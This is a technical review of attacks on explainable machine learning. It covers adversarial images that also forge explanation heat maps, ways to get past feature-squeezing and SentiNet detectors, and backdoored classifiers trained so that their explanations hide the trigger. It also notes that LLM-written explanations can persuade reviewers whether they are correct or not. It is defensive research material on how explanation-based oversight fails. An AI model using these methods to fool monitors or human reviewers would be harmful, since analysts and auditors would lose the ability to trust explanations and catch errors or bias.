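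A program with high precision in a test can also raise many false alarms in use, because real attacks are rare. If half of the test photographs were adversarial, the best result would mean a false alarm for about 0.35% of clean images. At that rate, if only 100 of 100,000 images were adversarial, the program would catch about 94 of them and raise nearly 350 false alarms.

Other detectors learn what normal explanations look like. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) trains a detector only on explanations of clean network traffic, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. The explanations come from SHAP, which divides a model's score among the input fields. For text classifiers, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) certifies a rate at which the explanation will include the words an attacker changed. The rate rises if the explanation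 lists more words and falls if the attacker is allowed to change more words.

### Who reads an explanation

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that explanations have no practical use when a person has no time to correct the output. This applies to traffic-sign recognition, since nobody reads an explanation while a car is moving. An attacker who only wants a car to misread a sign can therefore ignore the explanations. Engineers may read them later, when they debug the model or investigate a crash.

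A guard watching live video can look at the picture, which is usually more informative than a heat map. If a patch hides an intruder from the detector, the detector draws no box around them, so there is no detection to explain. Explanations are more useful to an investigator who wants to know why the software matched two faces, or to a technician who has found that the detector missed someone in a recording.

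Fraud analysts are the most regular readers of explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer whose model automatically approved 82.1% of payments and declined 3.2%. Analysts reviewed the 14.7% in between and some others that separate rules had flagged. An auditor may also examine the model later, for example to check whether it relies on a customer's ethnicity.

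Software is also starting to do some of the reviewing. *FAA Framework* (2025) presents a language-model agent that investigates card-fraud alerts in about seven steps on average and writes up the evidence. An analyst who reads the write-up depends on both the model that scored the payment and the one that describes it.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers seldom test explanations on the people meant to use them. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, found user studies in only 14% of the cases they reviewed.

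Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional fraud analysts to review payments to an online retailer, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time when they saw only the payment details, but only 51.0% of the time, about as good as guessing, when they also saw the model's score. Adding an explanation raised accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the explainer. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

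Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same analysts again under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, matching the true rate among payments under review, and the analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. The researchers mainly measured lost revenue as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Accuracy would have been misleading because approving every payment would have scored 85%, higher than the analysts ever did.

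The researchers also included two kinds of placebo. One listed random fields as the reasons for the score, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49.3% |
| With a TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 | 38.4% |
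| With a TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 | 40.5% |
| With a LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 | 38.7% |
| With random fields | 9.0% | 56 | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant fields | 9.7% | 62 | 29.9% |

The score made the analysts faster. The real explanations slowed them down without reducing losses, and the placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones. With LIME, the analysts said they were sure of their decision for 36% of payments, up from 24% with the score alone. They noticed that the placebos were poor and rated the information lower, but did not escalate more payments. But the study had only three participants, who saw the placebos last and may by then have learned to ignore explanations.

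Heat maps have had mixed results. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. A third of the images were adversarial. On pictures of everyday things, participants were right 72.4% of the time when they saw only the classifier's confidence and 72.6% when they also saw a map from GradCAM, a widely used explainer for image models. Participants shown a map that marked the most eye-catching object without using the classifier were right 72.1% of the time. On pictures of dog breeds, one type of heat map made people significantly less accurate.

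Heat maps did help with ordinary images. When the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, people with heat maps were up to 88.8% accurate, compared with 84.8% for people with only the confidence score. A tool that helps people spot ordinary errors may therefore be of little use against an attack.

Security experts also struggled with heat maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed two of them maps of clean and adversarial images. One saw little difference, while the other noticed that the bright pixels were more scattered in the adversarial map. An expert warned that an attacker could learn to control the scatter, which would defeat the automatic test as well.

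Written explanations may be more persuasive. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a study in which over 200 participants saw explanations that a language model had written for correct and incorrect answers. People reported nearly the same trust in both. The most effective false explanations read like an expert's, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. The study used general decision tasks, not fraud review, but reviewers at banks that let a language model write up the evidence may be misled in the same way.

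### What a forged explanation adds

An invented example shows when it pays to forge explanations. Suppose that 80 of 100 attacks pass the classifier. If people review a share $r$ of those 80 and catch a share $c$ of the ones they review, the number that slip through is

$$80\,(1 - rc)$$

In a hypothetical case, reviewers catch half of the attacks they review when the explanations are genuine, but only a tenth when the attacker has forged them.

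| Share reviewed | Slip through, honest explanations | Slip through, forged explanations | Gain from forging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 72 | 32 |
| 14.7%, as in the retailer's review band | 74.1 | 78.8 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 78 | 79.6 | 1.6 |

Forging explanations helps an attacker most where people review most of the outputs. Where they review few, the attacker gains more by improving the attack on the classifier. Forging may help even less than the table suggests if reviewers mostly see outputs with high scores, because a successful attack lowers the score and so makes review less likely.

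The catch rates matter as much as the share reviewed, and the drop from a half to a tenth may be too large. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' test, recall was 38.7% with both LIME and random fields. If forged explanations had no more effect than random ones, analysts reviewing every case would miss about 49 of the 80 attacks whether the explanations were genuine or forged, and the attacker would gain nothing by forging them. But random fields are a weak substitute for a forgery designed to reassure the analyst, and none of the fraud studies tested one.

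Noppel argues that explanations may be worse than none if an attacker can forge them, because operators may accept a plausible one without looking further. In the example, if reviewers caught 40% of attacks without any explanation, they would miss 48 in a full review, compared with 72 when forged explanations reassured them.

### What the attacker may want

*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) classifies explanation-aware attacks by how they affect the output and the explanation. The examples in the last column below are invented.

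| Type of attack | Output | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Stays the same | A car misreads a speed limit, but the heat map still highlights the number |
| Prediction-preserving | Stays the same | Changes | A model rejects a loan because of the applicant's ethnicity, but the explanation blames income |
| Dual | Changes | Changes | A payment with a stolen card passes, with reasons that suit an honest customer |

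An ordinary adversarial example changes a model's output without controlling the explanation. A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation while keeping the output the same, and the attacker may be the model's owner, who wants to hide a bias from an auditor.

An attacker who changes the explanation also has to decide what the new one should look like. Let $r$ be the honest explanation of input $x$, $\tilde r$ the forged one, and $d$ a measure of how different two explanations are. The attacker minimises one of these:

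$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{d(\tilde r,\, r)}}_{\text{untargeted}} \qquad \underbrace{d(\tilde r,\, r_t)}_{\text{targeted}} \qquad \underbrace{d\big(\tilde r,\, \mu(r, x)\big)}_{\text{semi-targeted}}$$

An untargeted attack makes the explanation as different as possible from the original, for example by pushing the most important fields off the list. A targeted attack aims for one fixed explanation $r_t$. A semi-targeted attack applies a rule $\mu$ to each original explanation, such as swapping high and low scores, or removing the bright spot over a patch and leaving the rest of the map unchanged.

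### Which false explanation would convince

Preserving the original explanation can work for a road sign, because an engineer expects the explanation to highlight the number whether the model outputs "30" or "80". For a payment, it would expose the attack, because the analyst would see an approval next to reasons for suspicion. The fraudster therefore needs a dual attack, which changes the decision and also produces an explanation that makes the payment look legitimate.

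The retailer's screen showed analysts the six most influential fields, with green for those that lowered the risk score and red for those that raised it. Someone forging an explanation would want mostly green fields. An explanation dominated by one field might look odd, though, because analysts interviewed for *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) said that all fields could be similarly important when a payment is legitimate. Noppel and Wressnegger note that an attacker can get a plausible target explanation by copying the genuine explanation of a real input. A fraudster could copy one from an ordinary purchase, but the reasons would still have to fit the payment details on the same screen. For example, an analyst who can see that the account is a day old will not accept "long-standing customer" as a reason.

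To hide an attack on a surveillance system, a forged explanation map should highlight parts of the image other than those that carry the attack. For a false face match, it would highlight the eyes and nose instead of the printed spectacle frames. An investigator who already suspects the wrong person may be easily persuaded, and Vadillo and colleagues describe attacks that make a model confirm an expert's existing mistake.

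Vadillo and colleagues expect almost any false explanation to fool a reader with no expertise. They expect an expert to notice a plain error and to be misled only by ambiguity. Suppose a crash investigator examines a frame that contains an altered stop sign and, further back, a genuine speed-limit sign. An explanation map that highlights the speed-limit sign would suggest that the car had confused the two, and the investigator might never check the stop sign for stickers.

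## One altered input that deceives both model and explainer

Zhang and colleagues built an attack, ADV2, to test whether an attacker could force a wrong output and still get a convincing explanation. If an explanation shows what the model relied on, an input that changes the output should change the explanation too. ADV2 alters an image so that a classifier assigns it to a class the attacker chose, while the explainer produces a map the attacker also chose. In the main tests, that map was the one for the unaltered image.

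### One loss with two parts

Let $f$ be the classifier, $g$ the explainer, $x_0$ the original image, $c_t$ the wanted class and $m_t$ the wanted map. ADV2 searches for the image $x$ that minimises

$$-\log f_{c_t}(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert g(x;f) - m_t\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_0\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first term shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the wanted class. The second adds up the squared differences between the image's map and the wanted map. No colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$, which was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the explainer.

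The weight $\lambda$ sets how much classification confidence the attacker gives up for a better map. In an invented example, image A has a probability of 0.9 for the wanted class and a map difference of 50, while image B has a probability of 0.6 and a map difference of 10. With $\lambda = 0.007$, A has the lower loss, at 0.46 against 0.58. With $\lambda = 0.02$, B has the lower loss, at 0.71 against 1.11.

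ADV2 lowers its loss with projected gradient descent (PGD). Optimizing for both the wrong class and the explainer's map from the start was slow, so ADV2 first takes a fixed number of steps, such as 400, towards the wrong class alone, then adds the map to the objective.

### Why the gradient gives no direction

This procedure fails on the simplest explainer, the gradient map. Most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so each unit's slope is either 1 or 0. Close to any given image, the network's class score is therefore a linear function of the pixels, and its gradient, which is the map, is constant. To change the map by gradient descent, the attacker needs the score's second derivative, which is zero.

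A network with one input and the score $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ shows the problem. At $x = 0.6$ the map has the value 3. An attacker who wants the map to be 0 has to move $x$ below 0.5, but the map is still 3 at 0.59 and at 0.61, so small changes to $x$ don't show which direction to move it.

Zhang and colleagues solved this by replacing the slope of each ReLU unit with a curve while the program calculates its gradients. The network under attack stays as it was. For a unit with the input $z$, the curve is

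$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z < 0 \\ z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant such as 0.0001. The curve jumps at zero but rises everywhere else. In the example, $z$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 0.995, so the map has the value 2.985 and falls slightly as $x$ falls. The attacker now knows to lower $x$.

The gradient can also vanish when the classifier becomes too confident, as may have happened in Fok and colleagues' attack on card payments. ADV2 avoids this by aiming for a probability slightly below 1.

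### Four kinds of explainer

The gradient map, called GRAD in these tests, represents one of four families of explainer that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Each family needed its own version of ADV2.

| Explainer | How it produces a map | What the attack needs besides the two-part loss |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD | Measures how fast the output changes with each pixel | Smoothed slopes and a softer target probability |
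| CAM | Adds up the features in the network's last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance to the class | Nothing |
| RTS | Uses a second network, trained to predict the map in one pass | A term that also controls the second network's inner features |
| MASK | Searches each image for the smallest area whose replacement with noise makes the class score fall | Alternating changes to the map and the image |

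MASK is the most awkward target because it finds its map by searching, and the attacker would have to repeat that search after every small change to the image. ADV2 keeps a running estimate of the map instead. It improves the estimate by a few steps, changes the image based on how the map is about to change, and repeats. The estimate drifts from the true map, so ADV2 reruns the full search about every 50 rounds.

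### How well ADV2 works

The main test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. Each photograph was assigned a random wrong class as its target. ADV2 produced that class in 98% to 100% of cases on ResNet and 96% to 100% on DenseNet, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. Controlling the explainer's map therefore barely reduced the attack's success at forcing misclassification.

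The table shows the average difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the ResNet maps of the altered and unaltered photographs.

| Explainer | Success of ADV2 | Map change, ordinary PGD | Map change, ADV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the bright areas of two maps overlap, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. The average overlap with the original map was above 0.5 for every explainer. On ResNet it was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 after an ordinary attack. An overlap of 0.5 is a lenient standard, borrowed from object detection. Two bright areas of equal size reach it when they share two-thirds of their area, so a careful reviewer might still notice the difference.

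The overlap exceeded 0.62 for every explainer on a competition-winning model that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven conditions. ADV2 also worked when it shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their colours, though this version was less effective against MASK than against the other explainers.

The success rates count only misclassifications. The researchers report map quality separately, as averages, so the share of images in which both deceptions worked is somewhat uncertain. They judged the maps by measurement and by eye, and did not show them to people whose job is to catch errors.

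### Evading a detector as well

A defender may have checks besides explanations, such as feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for a simplified copy that has fewer colours or some blur. If the two outputs differ a lot, the image is probably adversarial. The table gives the share of attacks on ResNet that each form of squeezing caught. The adaptive attacks are versions of ADV2 designed to evade feature squeezing.

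| Simplification | Ordinary PGD | ADV2 on MASK | ADV2 on RTS | Adaptive, MASK | Adaptive, RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours cut to 2 bits | 92.3% | 84.1% | 94.0% | 11.7% | 29.4% |
| Colours cut to 3 bits | 72.7% | 89.2% | 88.3% | 35.9% | 13.9% |
| Local smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 16.5% | 3.4% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52.3% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 51.7% | 29.4% |

Forging the explanation map did not help the basic ADV2 attack evade this detector, and with non-local smoothing the detector caught ADV2 more often than it caught ordinary PGD. The adaptive version adds a third term to the loss that penalises differences between the model's outputs for the image and for its smoothed copy. When the detector reduces colours instead, the attack first finds an adversarial version of the simplified image, then searches near the original for an image that produces similar outputs.

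Detection fell sharply in most cases, and the forged maps matched the originals about as closely as before. Their overlap went from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS. But the attacker had to know which simplification the defender used, and non-local smoothing still caught half of the attacks on MASK.

### Why the two goals do not conflict

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the attack works because each explainer describes only part of the model. GRAD uses only gradients. CAM uses the network's internal features but ignores how the output responds to changes in the input, and MASK does the reverse. RTS relies on a second network that may have learned something different from what the classifier does. If each explainer captures one aspect of the model, the attacker only has to keep that aspect looking normal.

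One test of the ADV2 attack used a random target class and a random target map, which was a bright rectangle or circle placed anywhere on the image. If an explainer were tightly bound to the classifier, hardly any image should produce both. ADV2 still reached the target class in 99% to 100% of cases. With CAM, the resulting maps differed from the target map by 0.04 and from the original map by 0.50, so the attacker had nearly full control of the map. With GRAD, the differences were 0.10 and 0.16, so control was much weaker. In a second test, the target map came from a real photograph of a third class, and the attack reached the target class every time.

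The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can set the output and the map separately, but weaker evidence about why this is possible. A picture with 150,528 input values gives an attacker a lot of freedom, and an explainer might describe the model well on ordinary pictures yet still be easy to manipulate with specially constructed ones.

Why did GRAD resist? The attack uses the gradient to change the output, so it is hard to leave the gradient itself untouched. For a related explainer, integrated gradients, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on what an attacker can do. The values in an integrated-gradients map add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a fixed baseline, such as a blank image. If $m_0$ and $m$ are the maps of the original and the altered image, then

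$$f(x) - f(x_0) = \sum_i \big(m_i - m_{0,i}\big) \le \sum_i \big|m_i - m_{0,i}\big|$$

The map must therefore change in total by at least as much as the output does, but this is a weak constraint. If the probability of the wrong class has to rise by 0.9, the attacker can spread the required change over all 150,528 values at about 0.000006 each, which nobody would see.

### A different explainer as a check

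An attack that forges one explainer's map usually fails against another explainer. The table below shows how much the maps differed from the originals when Zhang and colleagues built the attack on one explainer (rows) and computed the map with another (columns).

| Attack built on | CAM | GRAD | MASK | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GRAD | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
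| MASK | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| RTS | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| None (ordinary PGD) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

When an attack built on one explainer is tested on another, most of the figures are close to those for an ordinary attack that ignores the explainer. Attacks built on CAM transfer slightly, especially to RTS, while those built on MASK make the RTS map far worse than an ordinary attack does. A defender who runs a second explainer from another family therefore has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong.

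Explainers disagree even about unaltered images, so disagreement does not prove an attack, and somebody has to decide how much is suspicious. An attacker who expects several explainers can also add a term for each one to the loss. Zhang and colleagues left both problems to later work. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists combining explanations among the existing defences.

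### Hiding a patch from the heat map

ADV2 spreads a faint change over the whole picture, so it is hard to say what an accurate map of the altered picture would look like. If the attacker instead uses a patch, which changes only the pixels inside a small square, the cause of the wrong output must lie in that square, and a map that leaves it dark is misleading.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used this to test GradCAM, a variant of CAM. Their patch covered about 8% of the picture, in a corner away from the main object. To the usual loss for the wanted class they added the share of the heat map that falls on the patch:

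$$-\log f_{c_t}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} \hat G_i(x)$$

Here $\hat G$ is the GradCAM map for the wrong class, scaled so that its values add up to 1.

| Network | Ordinary patch: success | Ordinary patch: share of map on patch | Hidden patch: success | Hidden patch: share of map on patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
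| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

A map that is equally bright everywhere would put 8.2% of its brightness on the patch, so the hidden patches attract no special attention. Unlike in ADV2, hiding made the attack succeed less often, and on VGG19 it eliminated more than a fifth of the successes. An unusually dark corner might reveal the patch, so the researchers also made a version that brightens the opposite corner. This version succeeded in 83.5% of cases, with 15.0% of the map's brightness on the patch.

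The patches also stayed partly hidden from a different explainer, which slides a small black square over the picture and records how much the score drops. In its maps, 31.6% of the map fell on the hidden patch, compared with 80.4% for an ordinary one. That is still nearly four times the patch's share of the picture, so a reviewer with maps from both explainers might well find it.

*SentiNet* (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a detector that uses GradCAM to pick out suspicious regions. Its designers tried to make patches that would escape the detector, but the patches fooled the classifier and stayed hidden only about 10% of the time. They concluded that dimming the heat map directly weakens the attack.

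The difference may come from what each team counted. *SentiNet* required both deceptions in the same attempt, whereas Subramanya and colleagues averaged the two separately. *SentiNet* also deals with universal patches, which must work on many pictures, while most of the hidden patches in the other study were made for a single picture. This second difference cannot fully explain the gap, because Subramanya and colleagues also made universal hidden patches for 20 classes, and 19 of the 20 succeeded in more than 84% of cases on pictures not used to design them. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) has the same aim but uses perturbations instead of patches.

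### Attacks that need less knowledge

ADV2 and the hidden patches are white-box attacks. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) describes QuScore, which attacks both classifier and explainer with access only to the classifier's scores. QuScore first makes five adversarial images on a substitute network and its explainer, then tries them on the real classifier. If none works, it combines a stronger and a weaker image, makes small random changes and tries again.

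QuScore fooled the classifiers in 95% to 100% of cases on three sets of images, using about 150 queries on average. The median was five queries, which equals the number of starting images, so in at least half of the cases one of the starting images apparently worked at once. The median overlap between the altered and original maps was above 0.8.

QuScore has no access to the real system's maps. Its search selects only for wrong classifications, and the quality of the maps comes from the starting images. This works because the attacker prepares for the same type of explainer that the defender uses. The forged maps carried over to unfamiliar classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues' table suggests that they would carry over poorly to an unfamiliar type of explainer. A defender may therefore gain more from hiding the choice of explainer than from hiding the classifier's parameters.

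AttaXAI requires no substitute model but does need to see the explanation. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, assume that every query returns the class probabilities and the map. The attack minimises

$$\alpha\,\lVert g(x) - m_t\rVert + \beta\,\lVert f(x) - f(x_0)\rVert$$

The second term keeps the output the same, so AttaXAI is a prediction-preserving attack. The program estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the image many times and measuring the loss for each version. It then moves the image towards the versions with the lowest loss.

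The team tested four network-dataset pairings and five explainers, with 100 pairs of images for each combination. The target map for each image was the map of the other image in its pair. With 50,000 queries per image, the forged maps resembled the target maps, and the class never changed. Many runs stopped improving after about 25,000 queries. On one network, going from 10,000 to 50,000 queries reduced the error in the map by only about a third, while the measured change to the picture more than tripled.

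The gradient map was the easiest of the five explainers for AttaXAI to forge but the hardest of the four for ADV2. This could be because ADV2 has to change the model's output, which disturbs the gradient, while AttaXAI does not have to change the output.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues think an attacker could realistically see the map. That may be true of a public service that explains its answers, but it is doubtful for the systems a car thief, an intruder or a fraudster would face. A bank shows its explanations to its analysts, not to the person paying, and nobody can submit 50,000 test payments with a stolen card.

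### Records instead of pictures

Results on pictures may not apply to records, which have far fewer values to change. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tried six published attacks on models that detect phishing pages, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. All six attacks leave the model's prediction unchanged. The two that alter the input both mostly failed.

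One of these two uses a genetic search to try to reorder the fields in a SHAP explanation. The order hardly changed. The rankings before and after the attack scored between 0.92 and 1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and the fields that moved were mainly unimportant. Some of the altered values were also far outside the normal range.

The other is a black-box attack from 2020 whose inventors reported success in at least 97.5% of cases on malware data. Mia and Pritom tried it on 50 records from each dataset. It succeeded on four of the fraudulent-shop records (8%) and on none from the other three datasets. The successful example they show had a fractional number of characters in a web address, which is impossible in a real address, and even there the ranking of the fields scored 0.975. The attack took between about two and 22 hours per dataset.

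This is a serious warning against assuming that the results for pictures hold for records, but it is not conclusive. The inventors had published no code, so Mia and Pritom rebuilt the attack from its description and may have missed something. Fifty failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. A shortage of fields to change cannot fully explain the failures, because the shop data had only three numerical fields, the fewest of the four sets, and produced the only successes. The other four attacks, which tamper with the model or with the data that the explainer uses, were much more effective.

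A payment fraudster would have to do more than these attacks attempted, by changing the model's output as well as the explanation. Suppose the explanation for the toy fraud model from the start lists each field's weight times its value. The entries for the original payment are +2.0, −0.5 and +0.5, and the attack that moved every field by 0.4 changes them to +1.2, −0.9 and +0.3. The payment passes, but the largest entry is still a reason for suspicion. To give the second field, which counts against fraud, the largest entry in absolute value, the fraudster has to lower the first field by more than 0.55 instead of 0.4.

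In such a model, the entries always add up to the score apart from a constant, so an attack that lowers the score also makes the explanation more favourable overall. The fraudster must still control which fields appear at the top. Neither Mia and Pritom nor the ADV2, QuScore and AttaXAI papers tested payment records, so it is unknown how often a real fraudster could do this within the limits on what a payer can change.

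### Road signs, cameras and the printer

The evidence for road signs is indirect. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) shows altered German traffic signs that a model classifies as "truck" while the explanation stays the same, but the attack worked only because the attacker had first put a backdoor into the model.

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered only the sign in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*. They trained a network on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs to add realistic rust, cracks and dirt, then searched for damage that made a classifier fail. The attack fooled eight classifiers in an average of 91% of cases on one set of signs and 93% on another. A printed "50" sign also misled a classifier in photographs taken indoors and outdoors, from different distances and angles, but the team gives no success rate for these photographs.

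GradCAM still highlighted meaningful parts of the damaged signs. A crash investigator might therefore see a weathered sign and a normal-looking map and suspect nothing. But Irshad and colleagues did not try to control the map, so an attacker could not count on this side effect.

The nearest evidence for surveillance comes from face recognition, using photographs of faces rather than surveillance footage. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) applied FGSM to five face-recognition networks and found that the region highlighted by Grad-CAM shifted consistently in all of them. An explanation-aware attack would have to prevent this shift, but they did not test whether one could.

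ADV2, QuScore, AttaXAI and the hidden patches were all tested only on digital images. The changes of 8 brightness levels in ADV2 and QuScore are probably too faint to survive being printed and photographed. The hidden patches are better candidates for a physical attack because they can use any colours. Subramanya and colleagues had printable patches in mind, but only pasted them into pictures at fixed positions.

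A printed version would have to control both the class and the map as the distance, angle and light change. In principle, an attacker could average both parts of the loss over many simulated views, as expectation over transformation does for the class alone. The map is probably harder to control, because it has to look right in whichever frame an investigator examines.

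## Tampering with the model so that its explanations lie

ADV2 leaves the model unchanged, so the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for every image. Noppel found that this took about 90 seconds for ten images on a consumer graphics card when the attack also had to control a GradCAM map. An attacker who can tamper with the model does the heavy computation only once, while altering the model. After that, anyone who adds a simple trigger to an input gets the output and explanation the attacker chose.

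Ordinary backdoors such as BadNets control only the model's output, and explainers tend to highlight the trigger. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) trained models whose explanations do not reveal the trigger. They describe their backdoor as the first to force both a chosen output and a chosen explanation. A first version of the paper appeared in 2022 as *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*.

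### Training a model to give false explanations

The attacker starts with a well-trained model and continues training it on a mixture of clean images and images with the trigger, half of each. For an image $x$ with the label $y$, the loss is

$$L(x, y; \theta) = (1-\lambda)\, L_{CE}(x, y; \theta) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

$L_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, $h(x;\theta)$ is the explanation that the model with parameters $\theta$ produces, and $d$ measures how far that explanation is from the target explanation, $r_x$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, as in ADV2, but here the attacker changes the model's parameters instead of the image.

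For clean images, $r_x$ is the map that the original model gave, so the new model looks normal as long as nobody uses the trigger. For images with the trigger, the attacker can choose among three variants:

| Variant | Label in training | Wanted explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed false explanation | The correct class | The same pattern for every image |
| Red herring | The attacker's class | A misleading pattern |
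| Full disguise | The attacker's class | The original model's map of the same image without the trigger |

Training on explanations has the same problem with ReLU units as ADV2 did. Noppel and colleagues also replaced them with a smooth curve during training, then restored them before testing.

### Tests on photographs and road signs

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and a network that classified 91.9% of them correctly before the attack. The trigger was a white square with a black border in the bottom right corner, covering 1.6% of the picture. The attacker's class was "automobile". The team attacked the gradient map, GradCAM and Relevance-CAM, a related method that passes importance scores backwards through the network.

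The table shows the results when the false pattern in the first two variants was a bright square. The last two columns give the average squared difference between the map the model produced and the map the attacker wanted.

| Variant | Explainer | Clean accuracy | Output with trigger | Map difference, clean | Map difference, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed false explanation | Gradient map | 91.7% | 81.6% correct | 0.60 | 0.12 |
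| | GradCAM | 91.6% | 89.3% correct | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 91.3% | 88.8% correct | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Red herring | Gradient map | 91.7% | 100% "automobile" | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| | GradCAM | 91.7% | 100% "automobile" | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 91.7% | 100% "automobile" | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Full disguise | Gradient map | 91.6% | 100% "automobile" | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| | GradCAM | 91.3% | 99.9% "automobile" | 0.07 | 0.11 |
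| | Relevance-CAM | 90.9% | 99.8% "automobile" | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The team rescaled every map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so identical maps differ by 0 and unrelated ones by about 2. For GradCAM, the difference of 0.11 under full disguise corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94 with the original map. But 0.11 is an average, and some images had much worse maps than others.

Full disguise also hid the trigger from SentiNet, the detector based on GradCAM. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the region SentiNet picked and the trigger fell from 0.71 with an ordinary backdoor to below 0.01 with full disguise.

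Noppel and colleagues repeated the attack on pictures of 43 types of German traffic sign, with "30 km/h" as the class the attacker wanted. Under full disguise, the trigger produced that class every time. The maps for GradCAM and Relevance-CAM differed from the originals by 0.03 and 0.04, and the gradient map by 0.45. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.4% to between 96.6% and 97.5%, depending on the explainer, but a buyer who had never seen the original model would have no reason to find that suspicious.

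The team added the trigger digitally, always at the same size and in the same corner of the picture, so these tests do not show that a sticker on a real sign would work. In a close-up of a round sign, that corner shows the background, where nobody can put a sticker. A usable trigger would have to be on the sign and work at many distances and angles. The attacker could probably achieve this by training the model on such views.

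### Where the forgery is weak

The gradient map was the hardest of the three explainers to control, as it had been for ADV2. It consists of scattered bright dots, which are hard to train into a large, solid shape. Forcing the false square also made the model about ten percentage points less accurate on images with the trigger.

One version of the red herring inverted the original map, so that the most important areas looked the least important. The team compared the resulting maps with the attacker's target using a structural score, on which 0 means identical and 0.5 means no similarity. GradCAM scored 0.10 and Relevance-CAM 0.14, both close to the target, but the gradient map scored 0.50.

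In another test, one model had four triggers, each a coloured shape meant to produce the same shape in the explanation. Noppel and colleagues write that this worked nearly flawlessly, which is fair for the models they trained using squared differences. When they trained with the structural score instead, the gradient maps scored between 0.49 and 0.50, so the forgery essentially failed for that explainer.

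Tampering with a model to falsify one explainer's output seldom falsifies another's. After training against GradCAM, GradCAM's map differed from the attacker's target map by 0.04, Relevance-CAM's by 0.35 and the gradient map by 2.3. Training against all three at once brought every difference down to 0.05 or less. The attacker therefore has to know or guess which explainers the victim might use, and covering every possible one would take a great deal of computation.

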